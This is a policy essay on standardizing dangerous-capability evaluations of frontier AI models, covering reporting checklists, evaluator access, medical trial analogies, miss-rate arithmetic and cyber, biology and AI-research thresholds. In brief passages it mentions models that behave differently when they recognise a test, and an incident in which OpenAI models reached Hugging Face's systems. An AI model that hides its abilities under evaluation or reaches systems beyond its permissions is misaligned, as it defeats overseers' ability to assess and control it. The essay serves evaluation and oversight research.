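| Conclusion | The company set its rule before testing and still concludes that the model gives no meaningful help. It expects its next model to pass 38%. Staff had four days to review the results, and one of three outside reviewers disagreed. | Whether the conclusion follows from the results |

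The company's conclusion is the same, but readers can now see that it depends on turning off web search. Without search, even the top of the model's margin of error is below the experts' average. With search, which the experts also had, the model outscored them. Readers might also worry that the grader disagreed with human experts on 7% of answers, when only 8 points separated the model's main score from the experts'. Readers can learn all this even though no other company ran the test.

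STREAM lets companies leave dangerous details out of a public report. Companies should instead show these details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement. This approach suits biology, where even a sample question may help an attacker.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate grading with a stylised report, so their example doesn't show how well real companies would score. But they argue that real reports frequently omit basic details. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can compare the result with earlier ones only if the company documents the change well. Meta's one-sentence finding on Llama 3.1, described earlier, would probably fail most of STREAM's questions.

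### What an outside evaluator can see

A reader also needs to know how much access an outside evaluator had. Evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information about it and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

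Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators. At level 1, evaluators can prompt the model and read its answers, but they get minimal information about it. At level 2, they get partial access to the model's internals and substantial information about it. At level 3, they get full access to the internals and comprehensive information.

The level of access can change an evaluator's conclusion. Deeb and Roger trained models further and recovered hazardous knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed. An evaluator who could only send prompts would probably have judged the same models safe. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception need to see inside models, because models increasingly behave differently when they recognise a test.

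Evaluators may also need access earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator, but the incident supports its argument about timing.

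Greater access doesn't guarantee stronger evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Suppose an evaluator with level 3 access makes five attempts at a task and all of them fail. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can exclude only success rates above 45%. A second evaluator, with level 1 access, makes 300 attempts that all fail and can exclude rates above 1%, at least for the prompts tested. A report that gave only the access levels would make the weaker result look stronger.

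A common report should also describe what evaluators did with their access and what they asked for but didn't get. If METR had not disclosed Anthropic's redactions, for example, readers could easily have overestimated how much of METR's reasoning they could check. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's arrangements will create meaningful oversight.

### What reporting standards changed in medicine

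CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, first appeared in 1996, and many medical journals now endorse it. In 2012, Lucy Turner and colleagues published a Cochrane review comparing trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT with those in journals that didn't. It drew on 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in the endorsing journals appeared more complete on 25 of 27 measures, though the difference was statistically significant on only five.

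The largest difference was in the reporting of allocation concealment, the precautions that keep staff from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Without them, a doctor could steer healthier patients towards a new drug and make it look better than it is. In endorsing journals, 45% of reports described these precautions adequately, compared with 22% elsewhere. More than half of the reports in endorsing journals therefore still lacked basic information readers needed.

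CONSORT may not have caused the whole difference, because journals chose whether to endorse it, and the ones that did may already have had better editors. Fewer than 8% of the evaluations adjusted for such differences between journals.

Two experiments suggest that a checklist helps little unless someone enforces it. *PLOS ONE* asked randomly selected authors of animal studies to submit a completed checklist with their manuscripts. The trial included almost 1,700 manuscripts, but none of the accepted papers complied fully with the checklist, whether or not the journal had asked for it. In a much smaller trial at *BMJ Open*, a researcher read each submission and told the authors which items from the CONSORT checklist were missing. This raised the completeness of the revised papers by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale.

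Public criticism may not be enough either. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading journals that endorsed CONSORT, a standard that asks authors to report the outcomes they had planned to measure and explain any changes. They found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 trials and sent the journals a letter about each of those trials, but the journals published only 23.

AI developers face less pressure to report fully than medical researchers do, because they publish their own reports and no editor can send one back. Outsiders can use STREAM to list what a report is missing, much as Goldacre's team did, but developers can ignore the list. A regulator could take the editor's place by refusing to accept an incomplete report as evidence that a model is safe.

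### Complete reports of favourable tests

A developer can follow every reporting rule and still choose a test that makes its model look safe. It could also run four tests and publish an excellent report on only the one with the lowest score. Under STREAM, readers would learn a lot about that test but nothing about the other three, and the developer would get most of the advantage calculated earlier for favourable method selection.

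Medical researchers address this problem through preregistration, recording what they will measure before they collect any data. The network considers this best practice for AI evaluations too. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large, US government-funded trials of heart disease treatments. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed too, and new treatments may have had less room to improve on old ones, but the drop is large enough to suggest that researchers had been choosing favourable outcomes to report.

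A public register of planned hazard tests would let outsiders notice when a developer never reports one of them. It would do less to stop a developer from registering only the tests it already knows its models do badly on. To limit this, an outside evaluator could choose one of the tests, or the regulator could require developers to explain which parts of the threat their tests don't cover.

Procedures can also reward paperwork. NIST's August draft on how organisations can build their own evaluations discusses Goodhart's law. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights warns companies against trying to show that a system has "passed" such an evaluation, and says they should ask whether they learned what they needed to know from the evaluation.

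STREAM has the same weakness. The company with Model Q could answer every question without trying once more to elicit a dangerous ability. If regulators or customers only counted the answers, filling in the form would be the easiest way to look careful. A regulator could make empty answers riskier by checking a few statements in each report against the test logs.

Shared procedures can spread mistakes too, though probably fewer than a shared test would. For example, the internet settings behind UK AISI's 2026 cyber incident were common at the time, so a standard written a year earlier might have recommended them. The network now advises evaluators to turn off internet access where it isn't essential. If every evaluator applied this advice too broadly, they could all underestimate what models can do online.

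The main drawback of leaving the tests unstandardized is that readers get no single number to compare. If one model scores 30% on its developer's test and another scores 50% on a different test, readers can't tell which is more dangerous, even from two perfect reports. A regulator that wants to apply one threshold to every company needs at least some common tasks, or an evaluator who judges all the evidence by the same standard.

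Developers that use different tests could make their results partly comparable by also running those tests on the same older open-weight model. Suppose one developer's new model scores 20 points above the older model on one test, and another developer's scores 5 points above it on a different test. A reader couldn't rank the two new models, because 20 points on one test may reflect a smaller gain in capability than 5 on the other. But both results would suggest that the new models can do more than one that attackers can already download. A developer could pick a test on which the gap is small, so this works best if someone else has a say in choosing the test.

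### Best practice before formal standards

The UK government wants to develop good practices first and consider formal standards later. On September 22, 2026, the prime minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12, describes how the institute plans to help by working with developers and others on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". The institute doesn't want to impose requirements on developers.

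The institute says that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. This is a good reason to try a practice before making it compulsory. For example, if ten evaluators had tried the network's division of test questions, they would soon have learned how often it left too few questions for a useful score. A committee could then have corrected the rule before anyone had to follow it.

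The drawback is that developers can stop cooperating when a practice becomes inconvenient. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The institute therefore has a reason to avoid even useful practices if leading developers would strongly resist them.

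Medical journals had more power over researchers. For years, registering a trial was mostly voluntary. Then a group of leading journals announced that from 2005 they would publish only registered trials. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, rose from 13,153 to 22,714. Government buyers could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to buy a model until its developer has registered and reported all of its hazard tests.

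## Which conditions decide whether standardization helps

A common test can stop careless developers from missing a danger, but it can also make every developer miss the same danger. Which effect is larger depends on how well developers test now, how good the common test is, and what happens after someone finds a danger. An example with invented figures shows how these conditions interact.

### Five developers and one hazard

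Suppose five developers have each built an AI model with the same dangerous ability. Without a standard, each developer has a 60% chance of being a careful tester, who misses the ability 10% of the time, and a 40% chance of being a weak one, who misses it 60% of the time. Each developer's overall chance of missing the ability is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 30%. If the tests fail independently, the chance that at least one developer misses it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%.

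If all five instead use one common test, which misses the ability 20% of the time, they either all detect it or all miss it, so both probabilities are 20%. In a third arrangement, every developer runs the common test as well as its own, and misses the ability only if both tests do.

| Arrangement | Average miss rate | At least one developer misses | All five miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
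| One common test | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Common test plus each developer's own | 6% | 17% | 0.05% |

If a single undetected release is enough to cause the harm, a common test is much better than separate tests. This could be true of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it after release. Separate tests are much better if the developer that finds the danger warns the others, so that one detection protects everyone.

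Warnings will sometimes fail. If one developer's discovery leads all the others to find the danger with probability s, the chance that a dangerous model gets out undetected under separate tests is about 0.002 + 0.83(1 − s). This is lower than the common test's 20% only if s is above 76%.

Treating one undetected release as equally bad as five makes the common test look better than it is. By that measure, a common test that missed the ability 80% of the time would still look slightly better than separate tests, although all five dangerous models would usually be released. If the harm grows with the number of releases, the average miss rate is a better measure, and the common test loses its advantage once its miss rate reaches 30%. A test that started with a 20% miss rate and got worse by two percentage points a month, through age and gaming, would reach 30% in five months.

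The third arrangement does best on every measure. It would still beat separate tests if the common test's miss rate rose to 50%, because adding a test doesn't undo another test's findings. But this advantage depends on developers keeping their own tests separate and putting enough effort into them. If each developer had a 50% chance of copying the common test, the probability that all five miss the ability would rise from 0.05% to 2.3%. If developers instead put less effort into their own tests, and those tests' average miss rate rose above 41%, all five would miss the ability more often than with no standard.

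Extra tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, at least one of two independent tests will flag it 19% of the time.

### Seven questions of fact

People who disagree about standardization may be assuming different values for the figures in this example. They could settle much of the disagreement by answering seven questions.

| Question | Answer that favours a common test | Answer that favours separate tests | What would show it |
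|---|---|---|---|
| How many developers test weakly? | Many | Few | An outside evaluator retests every developer's recent models and counts the dangers each developer missed |
| How valid is the best existing test? | Its scores predict what happens in realistic conditions | Its scores predict little | Human trials, realistic attacks and incidents after release |
| How alike are developers' tests now? | Very alike, so there is little variety to lose | They use different methods | Testers plant harmless hidden abilities in a model and record which tests miss the same ones |
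| Do developers share what they find? | Rarely or slowly | Quickly, and the others act on it | The time between one developer's discovery and the others' retests |
| How fast can the standard change? | Within weeks or months | Only over years | The time between the first evidence of a flaw and a corrected test |
| Who controls the standard? | People independent of the companies under test | Those companies | Whether revisions mostly help the models of the companies that proposed them |
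| Do the test questions stay secret? | Yes | No | The gap between scores on old questions and on fresh ones of equal difficulty |

In the example, the common test has a lower average miss rate than separate tests if more than 20% of developers test weakly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade companies' safety practices, suggests that the real share is higher. For risk assessment, three of nine developers received a C+, one a D+, one a D− and four an F. Counting only the four with an F as weak testers gives a share of 44%. But the grades combine six indicators, none of which is a measured miss rate.

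Careful developers may also become less careful. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that the companies' newer, fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

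Less is known about how valid the tests are. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues describe a significant shortage of high-quality, widely adopted assessments. They also write that experts have no consensus on how to keep assessments valid as models improve.

A common test reduces variety less if developers' tests already share blind spots. Suppose the five tests always succeed or fail together on two thirds of hazards and fail independently on the rest. All five would then miss about 20% of hazards even without a standard, so separate tests would lose their only advantage over the common test.

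Evidence about AI graders suggests that some overlap is hard to avoid. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that adding a second version of a grader to a panel, retrained from the same base model with a different random seed, was worth only about a tenth as much as adding an independent grader. Removing one group of similar graders corrected the majority verdict on 150 of 319 answers that most of the panel had judged wrongly. Testers who measured such overlaps could avoid counting near-copies as separate opinions.

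Developers may be willing to share some findings. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities discussed by more than 100 conference participants, compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete but cooperate on safety information. It lists risk evaluations and thresholds among the information AI companies might share out of self-interest. In the 2026 cyber incidents, Anthropic's warning reached OpenAI through their common supplier in two days. But that warning was about a faulty test environment, and a company may be slower to reveal a dangerous ability in an unreleased model.

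Setting standards quickly can conflict with the condition that a few companies don't control them. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. Some said large technology companies place experts on several national committees and so influence several votes at international bodies where each country has one. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Yet attempts to include more people had slowed the work, partly because newcomers reopened questions that were almost settled.

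Formal standards bodies move slowly. Ziosi and colleagues note that the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes many technical standards, may go 3 to 12 years between reviews of a standard. Sarma and colleagues instead want a permanent, independent institution that renews tests faster than developers can game them. Such an institution could pay outsiders to take part full-time, so that it could move quickly without hearing only from companies.

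Testers could publish an evaluation's method but keep its current questions secret, as described earlier. This would satisfy both *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which calls for the design, scoring and difficulty of evaluations to be clear and ideally open to inspection, and the *Singapore Consensus*, which says testers should keep evaluation resources secure so that developers can't game them.

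### Cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies could adopt common minimum thresholds for three hazards. They looked for independently validated tests that were relevant to the risk and that models had not yet saturated. For cyberattacks, their best candidate was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which UK AISI had used to test successive models. The test had not yet been independently replicated, but it measured a whole attack, and software could check the result.

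In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. None of the four earlier models listed by Anterola and colleagues had completed it. OpenAI determined that GPT-5.5 had reached its High threshold and introduced safeguards. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold at the time, so its framework did not require it to do the same, although its model had completed the attack more often. Anterola and colleagues propose that every developer strengthen safeguards once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero, given 100 million tokens per attempt. This rule would have required both companies to strengthen their safeguards.

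The rule applies when the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. This condition was meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the outcome, but with the chosen method, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A model with a true success rate of 5% would therefore trigger the rule in 40% of tests with ten attempts and 92% of tests with fifty, so the standard would have to fix the number of attempts as well as the token budget. If the standard instead required a lower end above 5%, a model would need three successes in ten attempts to trigger the rule, and GPT-5.5 would have passed without extra safeguards.

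The proposed test can also probably no longer separate the leading models, because GPT-6 Astra has since solved UK AISI's harder Zero Energy range in every completed run. The older range could still help to assess weaker models. For the next level, Anterola and colleagues suggest the full set of 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, and they cite a top score of about 20% from a 2025 study. However, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of the tasks in OpenAI's own version of the test, so the full set may leave much less room to measure further progress than the 20% figure suggests.

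Most of the seven conditions still favour a common cyber test. Testers can often check directly whether an attack worked, and they can replace old networks with new ones. Developers already share some benchmarks and a major supplier, so they have less variety to lose. The main danger is that the common test will be revised too slowly. A common core test that maintainers replace every few months, supplemented by a different test from each developer, fits these conditions best.

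A common threshold would need to account for how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. On their assumptions, giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in gross harm. To keep that harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

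These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers guessed many of the inputs and left out AI's benefits to defenders. But the figures show why two developers with the same test score might need different safeguards.

### Biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe their lower thresholds for biology in similar terms, as a model that helps people with limited expertise or resources to cause severe harm. But Anterola and colleagues found no biology test that was unsaturated, had been validated across companies and covered the whole route from planning to use. The Virology Capabilities Test can still measure progress, since the best models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. However, it tests laboratory knowledge, not whether someone can carry out the work.

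Anthropic's trials with experts cover more of the route, but other organisations can't repeat them. Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just below the company's twofold warning level. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

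Written and practical tests can also give very different impressions of how much AI helps. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on completing the core procedure. A later analysis of all the trial's tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

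Whether the laboratory result is reassuring depends on the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect a trial should be able to detect. The result is well below that, at least for a typical task and models from mid-2025. But it doesn't rule out the twofold improvement that Anthropic used as a warning level. Two regulators using these different thresholds could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same trial.

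Whether standardization helps also depends on which outcomes the standard counts. Few participants finished the core procedure, but a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. A standard that counted only finished procedures would miss this progress. Researchers should agree on the important steps before the trial starts, because developers who chose them afterwards could pick the ones that suited them.

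These results favour standardizing the design of biology trials before choosing one test. Vaccaro and colleagues propose comparing people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. They also propose that government institutes register the trial plans securely. Developers could keep some variety by using this design with different tasks. Nobody yet knows whether a common written test would miss 10% or 50% of the models that give practical help, so a regulator couldn't tell whether the miss rate was above or below the 30% break-even point.

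### Automated AI research

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold based on speed. A developer would reach it if AI caused progress to run at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months. They would measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, comparing each company's new models with its earlier ones.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds amount to the same extra progress if OpenAI's "several months" means three. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which would produce one extra year of progress over a year. OpenAI's is a fivefold rate, which over three months would produce (5 − 1) × 0.25, or also one extra year. Google's threshold includes no number, so it is compatible with either.

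The two are equivalent only over those exact periods. A company that progressed four times as fast as before for a year would gain three extra years of progress without reaching the common threshold. Anthropic's scores rose 2.66 times as fast as the earlier trend in the 134 days before the release of Mythos Preview, well below five times. METR later estimated roughly double the earlier rate, which would not have reached the common threshold either, although Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own threshold.

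A threshold based on accumulated extra progress would avoid this problem. Mythos Preview would have added (2.66 − 1) × 134/365, or about 0.6 extra years. A developer could then reach a limit of one year through a short burst or a longer, slower acceleration. But we still couldn't tell from this measurement whether AI caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress worsens other risks whatever causes it. That is a good reason to investigate a company, but not enough to conclude that AI has automated its research.

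The example with five developers fits this hazard poorly. If one company discovers that AI is speeding up its research, other companies with different tools and computing power learn little about their own. Separate tests are therefore less likely to give other companies warning, and comparable measurements become more valuable. The most useful things to standardize are the index, the comparison period and outside evaluators' access to unreleased models. Evaluators would still need different kinds of evidence to judge what caused a speedup.

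### Standardizing in stages

Roberts and Ziosi recommend that formal standards bodies handle established matters, such as management procedures, while government institutes and industry groups write detailed specifications for testing new models. These organizations would work together so that a stable standard could refer to specifications that change more often.

Roberts and Ziosi considered letting newer organisations replace the formal standards bodies, as happened with internet standards. But internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together. AI developers have less commercial reason to agree on rules that mainly protect other people, so they may need pressure from governments and certification. Roberts and Ziosi considered the formal bodies' fast-track procedures too, but thought these would still be too slow and could weaken scrutiny. Their case study was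 fairness in language models, where disagreements about values are especially difficult. Their argument about speed applies to dangerous capabilities more easily than their argument about values does, though common thresholds raise both problems.

The best order also depends on which part of an assessment is being standardized. McCaslin and colleagues began their reporting standard with chemistry and biology, partly because experts seemed to agree more on thresholds there, and expected to extend it to cyberattacks and AI self-improvement fairly easily. Anterola and colleagues found that biology was the hardest of their three hazards to give a common threshold. These positions are compatible because developers can report biology tests in the same way before anyone knows which test they should all use.
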